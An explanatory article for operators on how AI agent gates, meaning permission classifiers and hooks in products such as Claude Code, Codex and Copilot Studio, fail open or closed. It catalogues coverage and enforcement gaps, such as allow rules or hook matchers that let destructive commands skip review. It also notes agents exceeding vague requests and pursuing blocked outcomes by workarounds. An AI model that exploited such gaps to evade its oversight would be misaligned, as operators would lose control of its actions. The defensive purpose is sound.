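# How AI gates fail open or closed, and how to document their failure paths for operators

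## What is an AI gate, and what does it mean for one to fail open or closed?

An AI gate checks an action proposed by an AI system before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The gate's decision on one action is its verdict. Gates matter mostly for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and changing settings on other people's services. Some gates are little more than a list of permitted commands. Others are AI models that read the proposed action and some of what led up to it, then judge whether it should go ahead. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and configures the AI system and is responsible for what it does, including whatever the gate lets through.

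When a gate does not work as intended, it fails open if the action proceeds anyway and fails closed if the action stops. "Open" here is meant as in an open door. Electricians use the word the opposite way, because an open circuit breaker leaves a gap in the circuit and the current stops. Software engineers follow the electrical usage when they call a component a circuit breaker, which opens to stop requests to a service that keeps failing. An alert that "the breaker in front of the gate is open" therefore means that the gate is receiving nothing, but operators can't tell from it whether the actions are running or waiting. It is safer to write "the action runs" or "the action stops" in a document for operators.

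The gate in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, is a convenient example because its public documentation is unusually detailed and includes its faults. Products with thinner documentation may well fail in the same ways, but outsiders have a harder time telling. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the product's permission prompts, and people who click "approve" that often stop paying close attention. Auto mode delegates most of those approvals to a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

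### One deletion, five steps

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clear out the storage we're not using". The agent lists the company's cloud storage buckets (containers for files on a provider's servers), finds one named after an old project and proposes a command to delete it. The bucket holds the only copy of several years of customer invoices. The gate should block the command, but five steps have to go right for it to do so.

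A gate can only review actions that reach it. The program that runs the agent and carries out its commands sorts actions into those that need review and those that don't. In auto mode, reading a file or editing one inside the working directory mostly skips the classifier, while a shell command such as the bucket deletion goes to it unless one of the user's own rules already determines the outcome. A rule that approved every shell command would let the deletion run without review, so Claude Code suspends rules that broad while auto mode is on. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete, and this one did omit a case. According to Anthropic's current documentation, before version 2.1.236 Claude Code left in force rules for a tool named Monitor, whose commands also run through the shell, and a rule covering the whole tool let those commands run without review. A class of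 actions that runs without reaching the gate is a coverage gap.

Next, the software assembles the gate's input. The auto mode classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls (its commands and requests to other programs). It does not receive the agent's own prose, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of the tool calls, which might contain hostile text. In the bucket case, the gate therefore gets the developer's request and the delete command, but not the file listing that showed the invoices. The input can also be missing something the user said. If the developer wrote "don't touch anything to do with billing" an hour earlier, Anthropic warns that this boundary can disappear when the software compacts a long conversation to save space, because the classifier rereads the transcript for boundaries at each check. The gate then judges the request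 without that instruction, and no error occurs.

Auto mode blocks mass deletion of cloud storage by default unless the user has authorised it, so the gate's classifier must then decide whether "clear out the storage we're not using" covers this bucket. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar case, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command deleting branches on the remote server. Anthropic says auto mode should block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. A gate can err by treating a vague request as consent, or by blocking the deletion of a bucket that the developer named and clearly wanted deleted.

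The verdict also has to reach the program that requested it. It travels as data, often over a network, and can arrive late, cut short or in a form the program cannot read. A verdict to block the deletion has no effect if it never arrives.

The last step is enforcement, where the software runs the action, stops it or asks a person about it. The action that runs may differ from the one the gate examined. Claude Code, for example, lets users install hooks, small scripts that run at set moments and can alter a command. If the gate approves deleting a bucket of test logs and a hook then changes the bucket's name, the gate has not approved the command that would run. Anthropic says Claude Code can deny an action if a hook changed its input after the server reviewed it.

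A failure path is a specific condition and the steps that follow from it, ending in an action that should have been blocked. Whether a fault opens such a path depends on the condition as well as the product. Claude Code denies the bucket deletion if the server's verdict arrives in an unreadable form, but it may run the same deletion if compaction has removed the sentence about billing. An outage of one component can also have different effects in different places. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent, the classifier reviews the subagent's work before the first agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable for that review, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note to verify the work. A report is less dangerous than an action, and the subagent's actions go through their own checks, but Claude Code still proceeds without the classifier's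 review here, while in other places it would stop.

Under some conditions, the decision passes to a person. When auto mode is unavailable at the start of an interactive session, Claude Code starts in manual mode and asks the user before most consequential actions. This works if the user is present and reads the question before answering.

Most products fail open under some conditions and closed under others. Operators therefore need a failure-path list, which is a document that describes each known failure path, what the system does when it occurs, and how operators can tell that it has occurred.

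### A missing verdict and a wrong verdict

People say a gate "failed open" to describe two different events, and operators who confuse them expect protection from a setting that cannot provide it.

An AI gate fails open when a no-verdict condition, such as a timeout or an unreadable reply, leaves it without a decision and the action runs anyway. This follows the established meaning in software security. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, applies "failing open" to a product designed to fall back, after an error, to a less secure state than others available to it. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine that should get it. When the switch's address table overflows, it may start broadcasting traffic to everyone, including eavesdroppers. MITRE attributes such designs to a desire to keep systems running and limit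 support costs, and says that at a minimum they give administrators a false sense of security.

In other cases the gate runs normally but gives the wrong answer. The classifier receives the bucket deletion, processes it and returns "allow". Nothing crashes, the log shows no error, and the program waiting for the verdict cannot distinguish it from a correct approval. MITRE's definition does not cover this case, because it begins with an error condition or failure and the software has detected none.

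A fail-open/fail-closed setting determines only whether the action runs or stops when the wait ends without a verdict. It has no effect when a verdict arrives, even a wrong one. Setting everything to fail closed therefore does not reduce the chance that the gate will treat "clear out the storage" as permission to destroy the invoices. Reducing that chance requires changing the gate's model, instructions or input. Limiting the damage requires a separate safeguard, such as a backup or credentials that cannot delete buckets. A known failure path that remains after all fixes and settings is a residual failure path, and wrong verdicts are an obvious source of them.

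The setting has no effect on coverage gaps either. It applies only when the software requests a verdict and doesn't get one, and in a coverage gap the software never makes the request.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a verdict is missing or wrong. When compaction drops the sentence about billing, the fault is in the surrounding software, but the gate still returns a readable "allow", so a fail-closed setting doesn't help. A missing verdict can also look like an approval. Suppose a program searches the gate's reply for the word "block" and runs the action if it doesn't find it. An empty reply would then count as approval, and the log would show an "allow" that the gate never gave. Operators can tell whether the gate itself produced a verdict for a given action only if the logs record missing verdicts separately from approvals.

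### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how often a working gate is wrong, counting only the actions it examines. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Technical papers usually call them the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. The invented counts below are for a gate that examined 10,000 actions and returned only "allow" or "block".

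| | Gate allows | Gate blocks | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is 99 ÷ 9,900, or 1%. Each rate uses only its own row. Keeping the rates separate matters because harmful actions are rare in this example, so a single accuracy figure would mostly measure how the gate treats harmless ones. This gate makes 109 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts. A gate that allowed everything would make only 100, so it would score better on accuracy even though it would stop no harmful actions.

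Because dangerous actions are rare, even a good gate can look clumsy to its users. Of the 189 actions the gate blocked, 99 were harmless, even though its false-alarm rate was only 1%. Somebody reviewing those blocks might be tempted to loosen the gate, which usually makes it miss more dangerous actions. Anthropic describes this trade-off in auto mode, where a quick first filter errs towards blocking and a slower second stage clears most of the false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through. Together, the two stages missed 17% of a small test set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

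Both definitions count only actions examined by the gate. If the bucket deletion runs through a coverage gap, or during a timeout on a gate that fails open, it appears in neither row of the table. Far more than 10% of all harmful actions can therefore get through even when the miss rate is 10%. A gate that refers the deletion to a person has not allowed it, so the miss rate does not rise, but the person may still approve it.

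### Fail-safe defaults, vaults and fire exits

An early source of the preference for failing closed is Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on protecting information in shared computers. One of its eight design principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless something explicitly grants it. Smith (2012) reviewed how the principles had aged and counted this one among the five that still thrive, often in the narrower form "deny by default".

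Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the designers of a large system will overlook something. If the system works from a list of what it permits, an oversight makes it refuse something legitimate, and a user soon complains. If it works from a list of what it forbids, an oversight lets something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. For the bucket, a block list that omits one of the provider's deletion commands seems fine until an agent uses that command, whereas users would quickly report a harmless command missing from an allow list.

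Auto mode combines the two approaches. Its block rules, of which there are more than twenty by default, list what is forbidden. But according to Anthropic, its instructions on consent count anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

Denying by default is also different from failing closed, although gates often do both. A gate that denies by default blocks any action its rules don't cover while it is working, whereas a gate that fails closed blocks actions when it stops working. A gate could allow everything not on its block list and still block every action during an outage.

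Failing safe can mean failing open. A bank vault should stay locked when the power fails, because the worst result is that staff cannot get in for a few hours, but a fire exit with an electric lock should release, because people may be trapped behind it. Smith illustrates fail-safe defaults with the back door of a shop, which has to do both: stay locked against thieves outside and open from the inside in an emergency. He adds that the 1975 wording applies to safety and control systems as well as to access control, which makes it broader than "deny by default".

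Failing closed is safe for the bucket, because blocking the deletion during an outage only delays it, while letting it run may destroy the invoices for good. But if an intruder is copying those invoices with a stolen password and the agent proposes to cancel the password, a gate that fails closed blocks the cancellation and leaves the intruder with access.

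## What happens when the gate returns no verdict?

When the check on the bucket deletion ends without a verdict, the program that requested the check still has to run the deletion, drop it or ask a person. It can retry the check first, but it faces the same choice if the retry fails. In most products, a developer made that choice in advance, in code or in a default setting, and an operator who hasn't looked it up will discover it during the first outage.

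### Seven no-verdict conditions

A timeout occurs when the calling software stops waiting for the gate, even though the gate may be working normally. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a classifier that screens prompts to coding agents for passwords, personal data and confidential material. It checks prompts rather than actions, but it is subject to the same faults as a gate. On a test set of 927 prompts, half the replies arrived within 669 milliseconds, while the slowest 5% took about 2.4 seconds or longer. With a one-second limit, at least 1 check in 20 would have ended without a verdict even though every component was working. PolicyGuard waits ten seconds by default and then blocks the prompt. The calling software also needs a rule for verdicts that arrive after it has timed out. If the agent has moved on to a different deletion, a late "allow" for the old one must not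 release the new one.

In a service outage, the gate is down or answers every request with a server error. Until the service recovers, the software treats every action that needs a check as it would any action without a verdict. Even if it blocks those actions, some work can continue, such as the file reads and edits that Claude Code doesn't send to its classifier. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a gate called Auto-review that examines only actions needing permission beyond the agent's sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to review. The other 9,280 would not have depended on the reviewer.

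Some apparent outages are configuration mistakes that last until someone fixes them. For example, companies can run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts AI models. Anthropic says that if a company's account lacks permission to use the classifier's model, every check fails until someone grants access. The message still describes the model as "temporarily unavailable", so an operator could easily wait for it to recover instead of getting access.

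A rate limit refuses requests once an account has sent too many in a given period. This is most likely when the agent is busiest, for instance when several subagents are working at once and each needs its actions checked. If the agent and the gate share a quota, the agent can use up the capacity needed to check its actions. The software must then either slow the agent to the rate at which checks are available or let it continue unchecked.

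After a network failure, the calling software can't tell whether the request or the gate's reply was lost. Office networks can cause these failures without a visible outage. If verdicts keep going missing in Claude Code, Anthropic advises users behind a proxy to check whether it truncates or rewrites replies. Expired logins can also prevent a verdict. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it checked until the token was refreshed. Claude Code now refreshes the token and retries once.

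An unreadable reply is a particular hazard when the gate is a language model, because the model writes its verdict as text and doesn't always keep to the required format. In the PolicyGuard test, 93 of the 927 replies were not valid JSON, the structured format the software expected. Park and colleagues say the system blocks a prompt when the reply isn't valid JSON, but they also report recovering these decisions by reading the replies more leniently. If the 93 were spread evenly over the test set, blocking them all would have stopped about 56 of the 559 harmless prompts, compared with the 17 that the classifier wrongly blocked. Lenient reading avoids most of these unnecessary blocks, but it is safe only if the software accepts an explicit "allow" and treats anything doubtful as no verdict. The problem also varies by model. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 8B produced valid JSON 84.5%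 of the time and two other models always did.

An input can also be too long for the gate. Every language model has a context window, the most text it can take in at once, and a gate that reads the conversation along with the proposed action may eventually exceed it. Sending the same text again won't help, and later actions in the session will meet the same limit. The software has to shorten the conversation, ask a person or stop. When Claude Code can't shorten it automatically, it asks the user in an interactive session. In an unattended run, Anthropic says, the action doesn't run and the rest of the run continues. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Error reference* instead described the whole unattended run aborting. An operator who relied on that abort as a warning would now see the run finish with some actions missing.

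The last condition occurs when another safety check refuses the gate's own request. A gate has to read suspicious material to judge it, and a filter in front of the gate's model may block the request because of that material. For example, if a developer has been discussing a malware sample, the filter might refuse the request before the gate evaluates an unrelated deletion. Claude Code then denies the action. According to Anthropic, it also tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should continue with other tasks, because the same conversation would trigger the filter again. A user who wants the action to run can switch to a mode that asks for approval, or start a new conversation without the triggering content.

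An adversary may be able to cause some of these conditions, so operators should not assume that the actions left without a verdict are a random sample.

### What the products do

In September 2025, Microsoft announced a preview for Copilot Studio, its product for building company agents, that let organisations connect an external security system to review an agent's planned actions. The rule for failing open was unusually clear. If the security system didn't answer within one second, the agent assumed approval and continued. As of June 2026, Microsoft still told developers of such systems that the agent would act as if the answer were "allow" unless it received a reply in less than 1,000 milliseconds. The same instructions define an error reply for invalid requests but don't specify whether the tool runs after one.

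Administrators now appear to be able to choose whether the agent proceeds or the query is blocked. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, which explains how to connect CrowdStrike's AIDR security service, includes a step called "Set error behavior". As of July 2026, it offered both options, and the setting applied whether the checker was unavailable or missed the one-second limit. The default is unclear because Pangea doesn't say which option is preselected and Microsoft doesn't mention the setting in its instructions for developers. Administrators configure each environment separately, so they should select an option explicitly in each one and assume that any environment nobody has checked fails open.

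DefenseClaw adds checks to coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, by installing hooks that ask a separate gateway program for a verdict. It has three settings with similar names, which Cisco's *Fail modes* disentangles:

- `guardrail.hook_fail_mode` applies when the gateway answers but the answer is unusable, for example because it is malformed or names no action. The default is `open`, so the action runs with a warning.
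- `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` applies when the hook can't reach the gateway or receives a server error. Operators must switch it on to block actions in those cases. By default the action runs with a warning.
- `DEFENSECLAW_FAIL_MODE` overrides `guardrail.hook_fail_mode` for a single terminal session and has no effect on outages.

An operator who changes only `guardrail.hook_fail_mode` to `closed` has therefore not protected the system against an outage. Cisco recommends this setup for deployments it labels "strict", and recommends blocking on both unusable answers and outages only for regulated systems shared by several customers. It reasons that stopping a developer's work because the gateway is restarting does more harm than a brief gap in checking. Overload could fall under either setting, because DefenseClaw treats HTTP error codes in the 400s as unusable answers and those in the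 500s as outages. A gateway short of capacity might return either 429 ("too many requests") or 503 ("service unavailable").

DefenseClaw also retains the older fields `claude_code.fail_mode` and `codex.fail_mode`. They default to `closed` and operators can still edit them, but Cisco warns that they don't affect the hooks' behaviour. An operator who sees `closed` in the configuration file could reasonably conclude that the system blocks on errors when it doesn't.

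Codex blocks the action in every case OpenAI describes. *Agent approvals & security* says the action does not run if Codex fails to build the reviewer's prompt, run the review session or read the result. It doesn't run after a timeout either, although the Codex app shows "Timed out" as a separate status from "Denied".

In one version of Claude Code's classifier check, the program on the user's machine sends requests to the classifier. In the other, Anthropic's server reviews the actions along with the agent's response. Both deny the action when no usable answer arrives, unless the conversation is too long in an interactive session, in which case the user decides. Anthropic says that in the server version, the agent's turn also stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict, although some denials don't count towards the ten. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied each action without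 stopping the turn, so an agent could keep proposing actions while the check was returning no verdicts.

| Product and check | Documented as of | When no usable verdict arrives | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, external checker (Microsoft) | September 2025 | The action runs after one second of silence | No choice mentioned |
| Copilot Studio, external checker (Pangea) | July 2026 | The action runs or stops, depending on the setting | Allow or block; default not stated |
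| DefenseClaw (Cisco) | May 2026 | The action runs with a warning | Separate settings for bad answers and outages |
| Codex Auto-review (OpenAI) | May 2026 | The action does not run | No fail-open option mentioned |
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | November 2026 | The action does not run, or the user decides if the conversation is too long | Users can switch to approving actions themselves |
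| PolicyGuard, which checks prompts (Park and colleagues) | 2026 | The prompt does not reach the agent | Length of the wait; ten seconds by default |

These entries describe what the developers say their products do, and an operator's own version may behave differently. Running and stopping both have drawbacks. For example, work halts when a gate blocks everything during an outage.

### Retries, fallback models and partial checks

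Repeating a check is safer than repeating an action, because asking twice whether to delete a bucket doesn't affect the bucket. Anthropic says that Claude Code doesn't resend a request to the main model if the reply breaks off after a completed tool call, because resending it could run the same call twice.

How much a retry helps depends on why the check failed. If 5% of checks time out, each independently of the others, one retry reduces missing verdicts to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). During an outage, the failures share a cause, so the retry will probably fail too. Retries can also delay the action. Three attempts with a ten-second limit each can hold it up for 30 seconds, and a checker with one second to answer Copilot Studio has to fit any retries of its own into that second.

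The agent may retry too, by proposing the action again after learning that it didn't run. It might instead look for another way to get the same result, such as deleting the bucket's files one at a time, so the wording of the message it receives matters. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex instructs the agent after a denial not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. After a timeout, the agent is informed that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Codex also interrupts the turn after three consecutive denials, and any result other than a denial resets the count. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a timeout resets it. If it does, a reviewer that often times out would delay the interruption.

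Retry code can also treat a verdict as a fault. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can set up a policy check that denies requests to the model because of their content. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.239, Claude Code could resend a denied request, sometimes to a fallback model, before showing the user the denial. It no longer does so, because switching models doesn't change the content that caused the denial. Software shouldn't retry after a gate's "block" either. If it handles the block like a dropped connection and retries until it gets a different answer, one wrong answer from the gate is enough to let the action through.

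A fallback model takes over when the usual model is unavailable, so the gate still returns a verdict, but that verdict may be much worse. Park and colleagues gave four models the same instructions and the same 927 prompts. Their main model stopped 96.5% of the sensitive prompts, counting those it referred for review, and Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1%. Switching from the main model to Llama would let through about ten times as many sensitive prompts. No fail-closed setting would trigger, because every check would still return a verdict. The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% for the four models, which leaves out the Llama result. Operators who use a fallback model should measure it separately and log which model gave each verdict.

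In a partial check, the gate returns a verdict after examining only some of what it was supposed to examine. The software might send only the most recent part of a long conversation, or a gate that combines several detectors might return "allow" when one has timed out and the others have found nothing. In the bucket example, the missing part could be the instruction not to touch billing. A partial "block" can stand because one good reason is enough to stop a deletion, but a partial "allow" should count as no verdict unless the designers have decided that the missing part isn't needed. Some checks are partial by design. Copilot Studio sends AIDR the user's message and recent conversation, but according to Pangea, AIDR analyses only the tool's name and inputs.

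### Why "skipped" must not be recorded as "clean"

Logging unchecked actions as "allowed" can hide many missing verdicts. Take the earlier invented gate, which blocked 189 of 10,000 actions, and suppose that 5% of its checks now time out and the software records them as approvals. If the timeouts are spread evenly, blocks drop from 189 to about 180. Nobody is likely to investigate such a small drop, yet 500 actions have run without a verdict, and the bucket deletion may be one of them. The false approvals also distort the miss rate.

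If a gate records missing verdicts as blocks, an outage looks like a burst of false alarms, and somebody may loosen the gate's rules to fix a network problem. Agents can also be misled. Before version 2.1.225, when another safety check refused the classifier's request, Claude Code gave the agent the same message as for a real block. According to Anthropic, it also counted these refusals towards the limits at which auto mode pauses.

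Even a system that handles an action correctly can keep an incomplete record of it. Claude Code's "Recently denied" list shows actions that auto mode stopped, but Anthropic says it omits denials that occurred because the classifier's reply was unreadable or another safety check refused the classifier's request. Counting outages from this list alone will therefore give too low a number. In the conversation transcript, a genuine block appears as "Denied by auto mode classifier" or "Blocked by classifier", while a missing verdict can appear as a dim row beginning "Not run".

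Cisco says DefenseClaw's hook writes an entry to `hook-failures.jsonl` when an unusable answer lets an action through. For an unreachable gateway, Cisco describes only a warning on the terminal's error output, which nobody may be watching on an unattended machine. Pangea offers a "No Policy, Log Only" option for AIDR that records activity without applying detection rules. An entry logged this way is evidence that AIDR received the action, but not that it found the action harmless.

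A usable record keeps the verdict separate from what happened to the action. For the bucket deletion during an outage, it would list the verdict as "none", the cause as "server error" and the result as "ran" or "stopped", along with the number of attempts. An operator could then find every action that ran without a verdict and review those first once the gate is working again.

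## Which actions run without a verdict, or in spite of one?

A gate can be running normally and still not stop the bucket deletion. The software may never send the command to the gate, which is a coverage gap. Or the gate may return "block" and the deletion goes ahead anyway, which is an enforcement gap. A fail-closed setting rarely helps with either.

### What auto mode doesn't send to its classifier

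Anthropic first described Claude Code's auto mode as sorting actions into three tiers. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, along with anything the user's own rules allow. The second allows edits to files inside the project. In the third, a classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now puts the user's rules first and groups reads with project edits, but the same kinds of action still skip the classifier.

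Some actions skip the check mainly for speed. Each check sends part of the conversation over the network and holds up the action until a verdict comes back. An agent may read dozens of files before it changes one, so checking every read would slow it down for little benefit. Anthropic also argues that people can review project edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. This helps less with files that version control ignores, which often include local settings and data.

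Some project files control how other programs behave, so Claude Code has the classifier check edits to them even if a user's rule allows the edit. These protected paths include the version-control folder, the agent's own settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. The list can't cover files that matter only to one company, such as its deployment settings, so operators need to write their own rules for those.

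Reading a file changes nothing, but it can bring passwords or customer data into the conversation. Auto mode normally allows reads outside the project too. Claude Code prompts the user the first time it reads outside the project, but in unattended runs and background sessions the read goes ahead without a prompt. Operators can restrict these reads with `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`.

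The user's own allow rules can open a more dangerous gap. Claude Code suspends very broad rules in auto mode, but it keeps narrow ones, such as a rule allowing `npm test`, and applies them before the classifier runs. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument, such as a script path or option that the user didn't anticipate when writing the rule's prefix. Suppose the developer got tired of approving requests to list storage buckets and allowed every command that begins with the name of the provider's storage tool. That rule would also match the command that deletes a bucket. The classifier has a rule against mass deletion of cloud storage, but it would never receive the command.

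Setting `autoMode.classifyAllShell` to `true` suspends all the user's allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is on, so the deletion goes to the classifier. Routine commands then wait for a verdict too, and on some plans each check counts towards the account's usage. The setting affects only shell commands, so if a user's rule allows an external tool that the agent can use to delete buckets, a deletion through that tool still skips the classifier.

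Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the classifier reviews commands that delete critical paths, such as the user's home directory. According to one passage, the classifier reviews them in auto mode, but another passage excludes them from the commands that `classifyAllShell` sends for review. Operators can avoid the uncertainty with a deny rule, which blocks a matching command in every mode before it reaches the classifier.

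An action can also run without the user's approval when the rule requiring that approval doesn't match the command. Users can tell Claude Code to ask before any command beginning with `git push`, which publishes code to a shared repository. Anthropic says the rule doesn't match a push written with an option between `git` and `push`. The command then goes to the classifier, which allows most pushes to the project's own repository, so the code may be published without the user being asked. To catch these pushes, Anthropic recommends a hook that inspects the full command.

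Coverage also depends on the mode. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code runs almost everything without a prompt or a classifier check, although deny rules still apply. Plan mode is supposed to limit the agent to research until the user approves its plan, but Claude Code does not enforce that limit in sessions where `bypassPermissions` is available. The agent is still instructed not to edit anything, but if it attempts an edit or a shell command, the action runs without a prompt. A user who sees "plan mode on" in the status bar would reasonably expect Claude Code to block the action or ask first.

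Two people using auto mode may also have different coverage if they run different versions of Claude Code. Version 2.1.178 added a check on a subagent's task before the subagent starts, and version 2.1.222 added a check on messages between agents. An organisation whose developers update at different times therefore needs to name the versions in use when it describes its coverage.

### Checks that cover less than their names suggest

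AISIX, a gateway from the software company API7, carries traffic between a company's applications and the AI models and tools they use. Operators can attach checks called guardrails. Most of these screen text, but they can also check the inputs an agent sends to an external tool, which makes them gates for those actions. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* says that no guardrail runs on the Files routes, the addresses that applications use to upload, list, download and delete files. Text that a guardrail would block in a chat message therefore passes through in an uploaded file, even if the guardrail is set to fail closed.

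Operators can't see this gap in AISIX's records, because the usage record for a file request has an empty section for guardrail evidence and no marker explaining why. API7 warns operators not to take the empty section as confirmation that guardrails covered the request, and advises them to screen files before they reach the gateway.

Ordinary administration can also leave requests unchecked in AISIX. A guardrail works only where someone has attached it, for example to a model, a team or the whole environment. If an administrator deletes the only model a guardrail covers, the guardrail remains in the configuration but checks nothing. The dashboard marks it "Not attached" and the gateway logs one warning. A guardrail attached to one model doesn't check requests sent to a group that contains the model, even when the gateway passes them to that model. A guardrail attached to a wildcard such as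 `openai/*` stops covering a model as soon as someone gives that model its own entry.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, whether tool guardrails check a call depends on the type of tool. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, they run before and after each call to a function tool that the developer has defined, but not for tools hosted by OpenAI or for the SDK's built-in shell, computer-control and file-patching tools. An agent could therefore delete a bucket through the shell even if the developer had put a guardrail on a custom "delete bucket" function. OpenAI also notes that tool guardrails don't apply when one agent hands a task to another, because the SDK processes the handoff separately.

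The SDK's input guardrails check the user's request only if the agent is the first in the workflow, and its output guardrails check the answer only if the agent is the last. Neither runs for an agent in the middle of the workflow, even if both are attached to it.

Copilot Studio's external checkers have a similar limit. According to Pangea, the checkers support only agents that choose their tools during the conversation, not the older "classic" agents, which follow steps written in advance. Turning on a checker for an environment may therefore leave some of its agents uncovered.

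A small configuration error can also keep a gate from running. A hook in Claude Code can block an action before it runs, and a setting called a matcher determines which tools trigger the hook. External tools have names that begin with `mcp`, for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other services. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives `mcp__memory__.*` as the matcher for every tool on a server named `memory`. The shorter `mcp__memory` matches no tool, so the hook never runs. Until version 2.1.314, a matcher for ordinary shell commands also missed those started by the Monitor tool. Claude Code had closed the similar gap in its allow rules nearly 80 version numbers earlier.

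Gaps like these produce no verdicts, so a review of blocked actions won't reveal them. To find them, operators have to compare what the agent did with what the gate examined.

### When the model decides whether to request a check

The developer cdot65 publishes a plugin that connects agents to Prisma AIRS, a security scanning service from Palo Alto Networks. Four of the plugin's settings, including the one that controls access to tools, offer a "probabilistic" mode in which the model decides whether to request a scan. The plugin rejects any configuration that combines this mode with fail-closed. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* explains that if the model skips the scan during an outage, no scan has failed, so nothing triggers the fail-closed setting.

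The error message suggests two ways to fix the configuration. The first is to change the affected settings to "deterministic" or turn them off, so that the model no longer decides whether to scan. The second is to set `fail_closed` to `false`, which clears the error but still lets the model skip scans, and also makes the plugin let actions through when a scan fails.

The same problem can arise in any system that offers the gate to the agent as an optional tool. If the agent has mistaken "clear out the storage we're not using" for permission to delete the invoices, it has no obvious reason to call the gate. The agent is likely to skip the gate in some of the cases where its judgement is wrong, which are the cases the gate is there to catch.

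### Verdicts that change nothing

Many products can run a gate without enforcing its verdicts. AISIX calls this monitor mode. The guardrail examines the content and records `would_block` or `would_mask`, but the request continues unchanged. This is a sensible way to introduce a new rule, because operators can see how often it would interrupt legitimate work before they enforce it. However, they may never turn enforcement on, and the recorded detections could make it seem that the rule is protecting something.

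Some rules become report-only without anyone choosing that. CrowdStrike's AIDR, the external checker for Copilot Studio described earlier, can alter sensitive content instead of blocking it, but Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block" for the whole tool call. Pangea says that if an administrator selects an altering action, the rule reports what it found and allows the request. An administrator might choose to redact account numbers because it seems gentler than blocking the call, and end up sending them in full.

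AISIX has the same weakness on its passthrough routes, which relay requests in the provider's own format. On these routes, the built-in guardrail for personal data can't write a masked version back into the request, so it forwards the original text if masking is the only action its rules call for. Guardrails that use Presidio or Lakera, two outside detection tools, block the request instead. API7 recommends a block rule for content that must not reach the provider. For any rule that edits content, operators need to know what the product does when it can't make the edit.

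If the classifier finds a problem in its final review of a subagent's work, Claude Code adds a security warning to the subagent's report but still passes the report to the main agent. By then, the subagent's actions have already taken effect. The classifier should have reviewed most of the risky ones individually, so the final review mainly protects the main agent from acting on a compromised report. That protection depends on the main agent heeding the warning.

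### Checks that finish after the action

By default, the Agents SDK runs input guardrails at the same time as the agent to save time. If a guardrail finds a problem, the SDK stops the run, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tools. If the guardrail takes two seconds to decide that a request is dangerous and the agent deletes the bucket after one second, the invoices are lost even though the verdict was correct. This would count as a success in a miss rate calculated from verdicts alone.

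Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the agent wait for the guardrail to finish. OpenAI recommends this when starting the agent before then would be too costly or risky, and recommends parallel checks when a fast response matters more. For an agent that can delete files or send messages, waiting is the safer choice, unless the developer has put separate checks on those tools.

Claude Code hooks can be late in the same way. If an operator sets `async` to `true`, the hook runs in the background and the action doesn't wait for it. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool has finished, so it can tell the agent that something went wrong but can't prevent it. Both are useful for logging and follow-up, but the hook meant to stop the bucket deletion has to run before the command and make it wait.

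Streaming causes the same timing problem for text. A streamed reply reaches the user in pieces as the model writes it, so a check on the complete reply comes too late unless the software holds the pieces back. This matters for a gate when the text is the action, as with a message to a customer. AISIX holds the text back when an enforcing guardrail covers the reply. If every guardrail is in monitor mode, it sends the text as it arrives and checks it afterwards.

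AISIX must store a reply while holding it back. Guardrails with adjustable limits store up to 262,144 bytes by default, and AISIX blocks a longer reply. If an operator sets `on_buffer_exceeded` to `fail_open`, AISIX instead releases the stored text unchecked and skips the final check. API7 says AISIX doesn't record this as a bypass because the operator chose it. An operator who counts bypasses to find unchecked replies will therefore miss those released this way.

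Theory Delta's *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* (2026) reports that users see streamed content before the parallel guardrail has finished checking it. This is a single third-party report, but it fits OpenAI's account of how parallel guardrails work. The claim in its full title that guardrails "no longer block anything" once streaming is on seems too strong, because an input guardrail that finishes before the model starts should still be able to block the request.

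### Refusals the software doesn't recognise

A gate and the program that calls it must use the same signal for a refusal. When a Claude Code hook is a script, it reports its result as a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and 1 means failure, so someone writing a hook could easily use 1 to refuse the bucket deletion. But Claude Code treats 2 as a block and 1 as a fault in the hook, so after a 1 it normally goes ahead with the deletion.

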